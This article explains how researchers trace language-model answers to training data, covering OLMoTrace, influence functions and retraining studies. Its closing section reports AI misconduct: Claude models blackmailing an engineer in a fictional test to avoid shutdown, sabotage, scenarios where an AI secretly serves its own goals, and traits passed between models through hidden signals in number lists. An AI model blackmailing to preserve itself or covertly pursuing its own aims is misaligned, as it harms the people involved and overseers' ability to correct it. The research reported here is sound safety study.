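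Suppose a model writes "the ship reached Pisa and the harbour". The program looks for the longest match that starts at each word. For the first word, it looks up the entire output. The output is not in the list, but it would go between the last two rows, since "reached" comes after "left" and before "sank". In a sorted list, the entry that shares the longest opening with a new text is always next to the place where that text would go. Here both neighbours share only "the ship" with the output, so that is the longest match. This takes a single lookup, whereas a simpler program would look up "the", "the ship" and "the ship reached" in turn.

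The program repeats this for the other words. It finds "ship", "Pisa and the", "and the" and "the", but no match for "reached" or "harbour". It then drops every match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "the ship" and "Pisa and the".

OLMoTrace does the same with tokens and runs the lookups in parallel. Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list where the text could be. A match must begin and end with whole words, and it cannot run past the end of a sentence or line.

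### From matches to documents

Almost any English answer contains matches like "at the end of the", which are of no interest. OLMoTrace therefore keeps only the rarest matches, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in the corpus. In the toy corpus, "the" and "ship" each make up 2/8 of the words, and "Pisa" and "and" 1/8 each:

"the ship": 2/8 × 2/8 = 1/16

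"Pisa and the": 1/8 × 1/8 × 2/8 = 1/256

The program rounds up, so it allows one match for a seven-word answer and keeps "Pisa and the". Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest matches, but these led to less relevant documents.

The program then fetches up to ten documents for each match, picking ten at random if there are more, and joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores documents by the distinctive words they share with a query. The query is the user's question plus the whole answer, so a document on the same subject should rank above one that merely has the same phrase.

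The toy example has only one document to fetch. A user who opens it reads that the ship left Pisa, whereas the model wrote that it reached Pisa. The highlighted words are in the corpus, but the document does not support the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues evaluated the ranking by having GPT-4o grade each document from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match with what the user wanted to know. These grades measured a document's relevance, not its accuracy. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents got a 2 or 3, and the rest were at best on a broader subject. For an earlier version of the tool, a human expert grading relevance in the same way gave the first documents an average of 1.90, and GPT-4o gave them 1.73.

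### The Space Needle

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo generated the statement, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found these words in the corpus and listed ten documents that contain them. For most web pages in the corpus, the user can read the surrounding text and see the address where the crawler found the page.

The user can then judge the matching documents. A page from a city archive would be better evidence than a holiday blog, and the surrounding text might show that the author was joking or quoting someone else. The match itself doesn't make the statement more credible, because OLMoTrace would also have highlighted a wrong year if the pages had given one and the model had repeated it. Ten matching documents may not be ten independent sources, because web pages are copied from one another, and Poliziano would have set most of the copies aside.

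Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as a cause of the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. Ai2 made bolder claims in its press release, saying that the tool helps people "fact check model responses" and provides the data traces required for AI governance, auditing and regulation. The two statements are compatible if fact checking means opening the document and judging it. An auditor who counted highlighted sentences as verified would make the mistake that Liu and colleagues warn against.

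The warning about causes is just as necessary, since the model may have learned about the fair from pages that worded it differently. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 questions and answers from a small OLMo model, once by keyword search and once with an influence function. On average, the two methods shared 11 of their top 100 documents. Chance would produce about one shared document in ten such comparisons, so the methods agree somewhat but differ on most of the list. For a question about opening locked doors, keyword search ranked a document about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, third, while the influence function ranked it 9,772nd. Influence functions are only estimates, so the comparison does not show which ranking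 is generally more accurate.

### How long a match has to be

Short matches often occur by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched a model's training corpus for parts of sentences that were not in it. The matching parts averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest had 49. They also cite an experiment in which OLMo 2 32B continued texts from their opening words. It produced the next ten tokens exactly about a quarter as often for texts outside its training corpus as for texts in it, presumably because some continuations are easy to guess. For the next fifty tokens, the rates were 0.02% for texts outside the corpus and 0.74% for texts in it. Barmina and colleagues therefore count a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens, which is usually more than 35 English words.

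Their aim was to find out how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them do it. They tested OLMo 3 32B and two smaller open models, one of which had further training on Danish, and collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt. These are the shares of outputs with a long match, as ranges over four pairings of a model with a corpus:

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
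|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a new source similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Researchers who want to extract training text usually give the model the opening of a document, as in the third row. Barmina and colleagues compare the other settings with it by a simple formula:

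propensity = p / (p + c)

Here p is the rate in the setting of interest and c is the rate when the model gets the opening of a training document. A result above 0.5 means the model reproduced more text without an opening than with one. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained long matches, compared with about 9% when it received an opening, so its propensity is 0.414/(0.414 + 0.090), or about 0.82. Much of this text was unremarkable. Of 100 OLMo 3 matches that the researchers examined, 72 were computer code or coding exercises. The everyday sentences are a better guide to normal use. However, all three models were base models, and the further training that produces a chatbot could change the rates in either direction.

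Barmina and colleagues had to rebuild OLMoTrace from its description because Ai2 had published only part of the code. They also changed the step that joins overlapping matches. Suppose one training document has "sailed from Pisa" and another has "from Pisa to Bruges". If a model writes "sailed from Pisa to Bruges", OLMoTrace highlights the whole phrase, even if no document contains it. The new version joins two matches only if the corpus contains the combined passage.

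### Where the matches fall in a moral argument

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model copies its moral judgements from its training text. They gave OLMo-2-32B a large set of dilemmas and asked it to reason step by step and decide whether an action was permissible. They then searched the training corpus for text matching 26,382 of its English answers. About 3.1% of the tokens matched. Of these, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. Right and wrong answers matched to the same extent. They conclude that the model generalises from many texts and does not reproduce memorised verdicts.

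This may be true, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. A decision is only a word or a digit, so it could contain little matched text even if the model had memorised every verdict. The 3.1% also leaves out common phrases, because the researchers used OLMoTrace's limit on the number of matches. Some of the remaining matches were words the model had repeated from the question, or formulas such as "Step 1:". If the model had learned a judgement from a hundred advice columns that each worded it differently, a search for identical wording could miss them all. Farid and colleagues state that the matches don't establish that particular documents produced a judgement.

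### Renamed variables

Exact matching is especially unreliable for computer code. Someone who borrows a routine often renames its variables, the labels for stored values, to suit a new program, and a language model can do the same. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) imitated this renaming by cutting fragments from existing code and replacing some of the repeated names with random strings. They then searched for the originals among 100,000 pieces of code.

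They scored each search by the position of the right source: 1 if it came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and 0 if the search missed it. The averages, as percentages, compare OLMoTrace with a method of their own:

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
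| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A fragment of seven tokens rarely contains a renamed variable, so it usually matches in full. A longer fragment may contain several, and each one breaks the match. The remaining pieces are short and occur in many other programs, so the right source no longer ranks first. The newer method uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar pieces of code, then compares large numbers of five-character sequences. A renamed variable affects only the sequences that overlap it.

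The table may exaggerate the difference, because the paper describes OLMoTrace's fragments as altered code but says that its other tests altered only half of the fragments. But this could hardly explain a 45-point gap, because the researchers' method lost only four points when they raised the chance of replacing a name from 10% to 60%.

### What a missing match shows

If a search of the complete corpus does not find a sentence, no training document contains the sentence in exactly that form. Such a search can show, for example, that a model did not copy a poem word for word from a single document. The user has to search for the sentence directly, because OLMoTrace discards common matches and so leaves many matches unhighlighted.

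A failed search does not show that the content is new. "Piero wrote to his brother on 12 February 1461" and "Piero's letter to Bruges bears the date 12 February 1461" share little more than a name and a date, yet a model could learn the date from either sentence, or from an Italian text. In the scanned Latin books, one misread letter can prevent a match, because the model may have learned the correct spelling elsewhere and written the passage without the error.

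Researchers have begun to look for inexact matches too. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report finding significantly more memorised text when they count nearly identical passages as well as identical ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches corpora of trillions of tokens and, according to Barmina and colleagues, tolerates replaced, added and missing words. Such a program could match "the ship reached Pisa" with "the ship left Pisa". That would help someone trace the wording, but anyone checking a fact would have to notice that the changed word reverses the meaning.

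### Models whose corpus nobody can search

Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace can work with any model if whoever runs it has the full training data. A company with a closed corpus could therefore offer the same service, but outsiders cannot build the index, and the summaries that disclosure laws require do not contain the text. Even a public corpus takes considerable resources to index. Barmina and colleagues needed at least 60,000 processor hours to index the training text of OLMo 3, and the index fills 52 terabytes.

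Some researchers use a large collection of web pages as a substitute for a model's training corpus. Barmina and colleagues describe a study by Aerni and colleagues, who compared chatbots' answers with 10 terabytes of web text. Up to 15% of the output consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. Barmina and colleagues call such figures lower bounds, because the models also trained on text outside the collection. But 50 characters is about eight or ten words, so some of these matches are probably accidental. A page in the collection may also never have been in a model's corpus.

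When a company publishes a model's parameters but not its corpus, outsiders can start from a known text, rather than from the model's output, and test whether the model has memorised it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this with 200 books from the Books3 collection in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (2026). The amount memorised varied enormously between models and between books, and in extreme cases the researchers could generate an entire book almost word for word. Such a result leaves little doubt that the model trained on the book's text. The method works only for texts that somebody thinks to test, so it cannot find the source of an unfamiliar sentence in a chatbot's answer.

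*Olmo 3*, Ai2's November 2025 announcement of a new model family, advertises full traceability to the training data. The developer Simon Willison quotes Ai2's statement that OLMoTrace works with these models in real time. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies of each saved at many points during training. If researchers know when a model trained on a document, they can check whether an earlier copy already produced the matching passage. If it did, the model could write the passage without that document, which no search of the finished corpus could have revealed.

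## Retraining experiments: whether the text that states a fact is the text that taught it

To find out which texts taught a model the date of Piero's letter, researchers would have to run a retraining experiment, in which they remove or add chosen texts, train the model again and compare its answers. The same experiment can test data attribution, which estimates how much each training text contributed to an answer. If an attribution method works, removing the texts it ranks highest should damage the answer more than removing other texts. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models still got many facts right after researchers had removed the sentences most likely to state them.

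### Sentences with both names

Sindlinger and colleagues separated the sentences that stated a fact from the rest of a corpus. They trained one small model on the whole corpus and a second one with those sentences removed. Then they checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for facts that only the first model had learned.

The researchers started with a list of 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first, among an average of about 32 options, in three different wordings. One pair of models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, and another on up to 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A model can hardly learn a fact that its corpus never mentions, so the researchers kept only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in its corpus, which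 left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

For every fact the first model had learned, they removed all sentences that contained both names. If either name had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, they also removed the sentences that contained that name without the other. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% with Common Corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% with Wikipedia.

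More facts changed than these small drops suggest. The first Common Corpus model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the second model got 52 of those wrong. The total fell by only about 22 because the second model got some 30 other facts right that the first had got wrong. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw made Warsaw a less likely answer to the question about the Czech capital, so Prague could become the top answer. With Wikipedia, the second model lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained roughly 158. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and gave the two models in a pair their texts in a different order, so some of these changes would probably have happened even if no text had been removed.

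In both cases the second model kept more than half of the facts. It may have learned some of them from sentences that the filter missed because a name appeared in an unusual form or the fact was spread over two sentences. It could also have guessed, just as someone who has read nothing about a particular Polish composer can still pick Warsaw from a list of possible birthplaces.

### The ten highest-ranked sentences

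Sindlinger and colleagues then tried to trace the lost facts with three attribution methods that simplify the influence formula. GradSim ignores the Hessian, K-FAC builds this table from two much smaller ones for each layer of the network, and TrackStar estimates it from how compressed gradients vary together. For each fact, they took a true sentence and a false one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". They then ranked the training sentences by how much more they helped the model predict the true sentence than the false one.

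At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences linked the two names for the Common Corpus model, and 26% for the Wikipedia model. This is far better than chance, because the methods had to find these sentences among five million others. It is still a poor way to cite the source of a fact, since most of the top-ranked sentences do not state it.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their scaling of the gradients, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. A few other results had the right kind of relation but the wrong place, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France.

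Some of the sentences with one name may have helped. A model that has often read about Paris is more likely to produce "Paris" as an answer, whatever the question. But the ranking alone does not show that these sentences helped, and nobody retrained the model without them to check.

The methods traced grammar better than facts. The researchers removed sentences with a certain construction and tested whether the model still preferred a correct sentence, such as "I'm not playing anymore", to an incorrect one, such as "I'm playing anymore". With the largest corpus, the model got 86% of these pairs right before the removal and 54% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the model's knowledge of this construction, unlike its knowledge of most of the facts, depended on the removed sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the same construction.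 The figure was up to 51% for two other constructions and 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself".

Keyword search (BM25) found the right sentences for "himself" every time because they contain that word. It did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The true and false sentences differ only in the answer, so after the subtraction the search matched on "France" and no longer on "Paris". Its results improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the true statement alone.

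### Removing every mention of a name

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, removed far more text. They used two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for which Ai2 has published the training text in its original order. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one point in training and still got right much later. Then they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, replaced some of the documents that came next in training, and resumed training.

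Replacing every document that contained both names, between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents, caused the models to learn fewer of these facts. But their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name eliminated this advantage in both models. Performance on other facts hardly changed.

The documents with one name must therefore have contributed something, unless the models had already partly learned the facts. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the most recent stretch of training text, and earlier text may have stated the same facts. They also ran the experiment in reverse, moving documents with both names to an earlier point in training. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Models clearly learn facts from documents that mention both names, but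 they also learn them from other documents.

The broader removal reliably suppresses a fact but does little to identify its source, because the source could be anywhere among the 17% to 44% of documents removed.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, got a similar result with less drastic cuts. They took a 572-million-parameter model that had learned English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Then they tested it in Persian on 500 facts, one of which was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were plausible.

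| Change to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences with both names removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences with the subject's name removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences without the names removed | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The last row rules out the possibility that the model did worse simply because it was trained on less text. Oji and colleagues suggest that removing the sentences with both names was not enough because the model also learns from the surrounding text. If one sentence introduces Einstein and the next is "He died in Princeton", neither contains both names.

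A model that never reads Einstein's name in Persian might also fail because it does not recognise the name. To test this, the researchers replaced the removed sentences with ones that mentioned him but gave no facts about him. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, so unfamiliarity with the name probably does not explain the failure, although the many repetitive replacements may themselves have lowered accuracy somewhat.

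The English-only model got 26.0% of the Persian questions right before it had trained on any Persian, so 32.4% is not much above the baseline. Some knowledge did transfer from English, however. With all Persian sentences about the subjects removed, the model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian if it had learned the fact in English, and 24.4% if it had not. The English-only model showed almost no such gap. A Persian answer can therefore come from an English page that shares no words or even letters with it.

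### Invented functions

In all these experiments the researchers had to guess which texts could have taught a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this by inventing the facts. Each function they made up always returns the same value, so f2, for instance, returns v2 for any number. Another AI model wrote short documents about each function in the style of tutorials, reference pages and so on. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on these documents. The names of the functions and values were new to the model, so it could have learned the facts only from the documents.

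To test the attribution methods, they gave the model an opening such as "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 used this wording or this number. They measured each method's recall, the share of the true sources that it found. If ten documents described f2 and a method ranked five of them in its top ten, its recall was 0.5.

A method called TRAK had a recall of 0.88 with 50 functions and one document for each. Its recall fell to 0.53 with five documents per function, 0.24 with ten and 0.07 with fifty. The recall of EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Keyword search had a recall of 1.00 throughout, because the name "f2" occurs in every document about f2 and nowhere else.

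As the number of documents per function rose from one to fifty, the number of times the model read each document fell from 200 to four, because Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant. TRAK also compresses each document's gradient, which has about 130 million entries, into 4,000 numbers. When the researchers kept 126,976 numbers instead, recall with fifty documents was 0.51, which means the compression caused much of the collapse.

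The researchers then added misleading documents that followed the wording of the test question exactly but described a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. Even EK-FAC averaged only 0.06, while keyword search still averaged 0.96.

### Two corrections

Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens and found that only a few in each document carried the useful information. They made two changes to emphasize those tokens.

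The first concerns tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −ln p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p. The researchers replaced it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), whose slope is −1/(p(1 − p)). If L is the usual loss and M the new one, the gradients are related as follows:

∇L = (1 − p) · ∇M

The usual gradient thus shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain. Suppose a trained model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the value "v2" in a document about f2, and 0.10 to an unimportant adjective. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 for the value and 0.90 for the adjective, so the method gives the adjective ninety times the weight. The tokens that state a fact therefore count less as the model learns it better. The new loss removes the factor 1 − p.

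For the second change, Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document, because averaging all the scores dilutes a few important tokens with hundreds of irrelevant ones.

The simplest method multiplies the gradients of the question and the document. In one test with fifty true and fifty misleading documents per function, its recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.35 with only the first, 0.30 with only the second, and 1.00 with both. Across all settings, the two changes together raised the average recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

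Ordinary TRAK, which was not one of the six, does not score single tokens, so only the first change applies to it. Its recall with fifty documents stayed at 0.07. The corrections also helped less with a harder task, learning rules such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to one queue and all other suitcases to another. The best corrected method reached 0.55 on these rules, while keyword search again reached 1.00.

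### What happens when the supporting documents go

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not whether it finds the ones that taught the model that fact. To study the second question, Yu and colleagues used an existing benchmark of 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia abstracts, with annotations listing the examples that state each fact. They chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned from this collection. Together, these facts had 11,522 supporting examples.

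They let each method choose 11,522 examples to remove, then trained the model again, usually eight times. Without any removal, the retrained models got 86% of the 50 facts right on average. The table gives the drop from that level in percentage points:

| Examples removed | Average share of a fact's supporting examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
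| All supporting examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Chosen by keyword search | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| Chosen by TRAK, first correction | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, both corrections | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every annotated example that stated the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples selected by the corrected version of EK-FAC lowered it five times as much, even though most of the annotated examples that stated the facts stayed in the training data.

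The last column helps to explain this. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose also made the model worse at recalling other facts of the same kind, which suggests that some of those examples had taught it how to answer, say, questions about birthplaces in general. A model that has lost this ability will get a birthplace wrong even if its training data stated it many times. However, performance fell about three times as much on the 50 facts as on others of the same kind, and hardly fell on facts of different kinds, so EK-FAC had also found examples specific to the 50 facts.

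The supporting examples may also have mattered so little because the model had already learned some of the facts from other text. Yu and colleagues picked facts that the model could not give before it trained on this collection, but their test may not have brought out everything it knew. And the annotations may have missed some examples that state a fact.

### Grammar without examples

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in grammar. They trained models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences with an influence function and selected the 60,000 most influential ones that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they trained new models without those 60,000 sentences.

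Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. This was true of all 15 patterns in all five models, and the median difference was about 12 points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search reduced accuracy less, and so did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, which they could try for five patterns. These patterns occur in more than 60,000 sentences, so the models could still learn from the others, which makes the last comparison less striking.

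Sentences with the pattern made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. The others often had part of the structure. In a test of whether the model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches", a sentence with the words "those products" was among the most influential. Most readers would call that a direct example of the same rule, but Dai and colleagues counted it as indirect because, for some patterns, their filter looked only for the nouns used in the test. The true share of direct examples is therefore higher for those patterns.

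Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy mainly on that pattern, by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on any other. The sentences were therefore not simply good general training text.

### Why keyword search and influence functions disagree

Dai and colleagues point out that researchers define a relevant training text either as one that states the fact or as one whose removal changes the model's answer. Keyword search does well under the first definition because a document that states a fact nearly always contains the names involved. That definition also favours keyword search because annotators and programs use those names to decide which documents support a fact. An influence function can also pick out texts that are about similar people, show the form of the answer, or make one name more familiar than another, because all of these can affect the answer.

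Checking the date of Piero's letter requires a document that states it, and keyword search takes less computation to find one and is usually better. But a developer who wants a new model not to learn the date may need to leave out more than the documents that state it.

Good influence methods do not win every comparison on the second definition, and poor ones can lose badly. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the original version of TRAK did less damage than keyword search. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that keyword search had matched to exam questions, and the smaller model's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. Removing documents chosen by a neural network that compares meanings did less damage in all six comparisons. The researchers did not test an influence function, so their experiment does not show whether one would have beaten keyword search.

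Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of them on five tasks and seven models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training texts, but methods that used different kinds agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that these groups of methods measure different things, though researchers call them all influence. An auditor who reports "the most influential document" therefore has to say which method found it.

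### In defence of attribution

Supporters of influence functions can fairly reply that many of the failures come from the approximations. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, GradSim, the crudest method, was consistently the weakest. Yu and colleagues got very large improvements without a new theory, by changing the loss and counting fewer tokens.

The tests may also measure something the formula was never meant to estimate. The formula predicts the effect of removing one text, so when many documents state the same fact, as the fifty texts about the shipwreck do, a low score for each can be correct. But this does not explain why irrelevant documents ranked above the true ones in Yu and colleagues' test, or why the two corrections fixed most of that problem.

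Deleting texts may also be too weak a test. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer, not which facts they know. Deleting the training examples that an influence function ranked as most influential, or counting them twice, had small and inconsistent effects. Keeping the questions in those examples but rewriting the answers changed the models much more than doing the same to random examples. This suggests that the influence function had found good places to intervene. But rewriting an example gives the model something new to learn, so a strong effect does not show that the original example had taught it much.

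Finally, attribution might work better on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which the influential texts for larger models resembled the question in more abstract ways. This would make the methods more useful for explaining general abilities, but not necessarily for finding the page that states a date, which might rank even lower. Dai and colleagues cite another study, which found that training texts tend to affect small and large models in similar ways. If that holds for facts too, the gap between the texts that state a fact and the texts that teach it will persist in larger models.

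### Small models and repeated runs

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and Nadkarni and colleagues retrained it for only 150 steps at a time, early in its training. Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to a model of more realistic size, but learning them damaged the model. In one check, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 16 to 30 points, depending on the task. Facts that a model learns gradually among trillions of other tokens may leave different traces.

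Nadkarni and colleagues repeated some stretches of training from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, and still got different models, which they attribute to small variations in how the work is divided among processors. On exam questions chosen because the original model had just learned to answer them, the repeated runs averaged between 78% and 90%. They therefore ran each experiment three or five times.

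Repeating the training takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, although each model had only 67 million parameters. Resuming from a saved copy takes much less computation, but it requires the copy, the internal state of the training program when the copy was saved, and the exact order of the texts. Outsiders can get all three only for fully open models such as OLMo.

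## Experiments on conduct: whether reading the training text shows what a model will learn

Developers also want to know whether a training text will change how a model behaves, for example by making the model deceive users or resist being switched off. The obvious check is to read the text, by eye or with a program, and remove anything that sets a bad example. In some experiments from 2026, the content of the training text predicted the model's conduct fairly well. In others, models trained on accurate paraphrases came to prefer dolphins, and models trained on lists of numbers tended to give violent advice.

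### Stories about good and bad AI

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, from films with murderous computers to research papers on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects the models that train on it. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on at least 550 billion tokens. The first got ordinary web text. For the second, a program replaced documents about AI, 9.3% of the main corpus, with other web pages. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, written in the style of sources such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The third model's invented documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the fourth's described AI systems that behaved well.

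The researchers then gave the models 4,174 imaginary situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful action to choose from. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve its own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these situations and left out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
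|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Someone who had read the documents could have predicted the direction of every change in the first column, but probably not the sizes. The bad examples raised the rate by six points and the good ones lowered it by 36. The bad examples made no difference in situations they did not cover. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the first and third models may have had little preference either way.

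Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it. A filter that deleted every mention of AI misconduct would therefore delete some of the best examples.

Tice and colleagues next trained all four models on the same conversations and ratings to turn them into chat assistants. When they also instructed the assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the one with the good examples 9%. But the model with the bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad conduct early may make that conduct easier to suppress in later training. Anyone who had judged these two models by their original corpora would have ranked the finished assistants in the wrong order.

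The experiment has two common limitations. Each model took about 20,000 hours on graphics processors to train, so the researchers trained each only once. The experiment also tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have encouraged blackmail by mistake, blackmail might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original corpus.

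They think the third explanation is largely right. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats, but in the tests it worked alone with tools such as email. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to that name. Further training with rewards reduced the misconduct, which counts against the first two explanations.

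The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AI characters who behave well. This reduced the models' rate of blackmail, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The largest version combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. In that version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has traced the behaviour to particular texts or retrained Claude without them. Stories about kind machines might reduce blackmail even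 if Claude had learned it from thrillers about human blackmailers. The closest experiment is by Tice and colleagues, whose second model chose harmful actions less often after they removed documents about AI from its training data, but that model was much smaller than Claude and took a different test.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that checking the behaviour in the training text may reveal little about what a model will learn. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always turned down an unethical shortcut, in situations very similar to the tests. Average misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. An inspector who checked only whether the assistant behaved ethically would have passed both sets.

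In a third set, the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas and faced no such temptations itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the situations that resembled the tests, although most readers would probably have thought those situations more relevant.

### Numbers from a teacher that prefers owls

In all these cases the training text had some connection to good or bad conduct. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found cases in which it had none. They studied distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model. Distillation is a common way to make a smaller model or pass on a skill.

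In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these, without the instruction about owls, and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It had named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

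Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers that preferred other animals, had no comparable effect. The change therefore depended on the teacher's preference and not just on training with numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait of another model from that model's output, although the output contains no reference to the trait.

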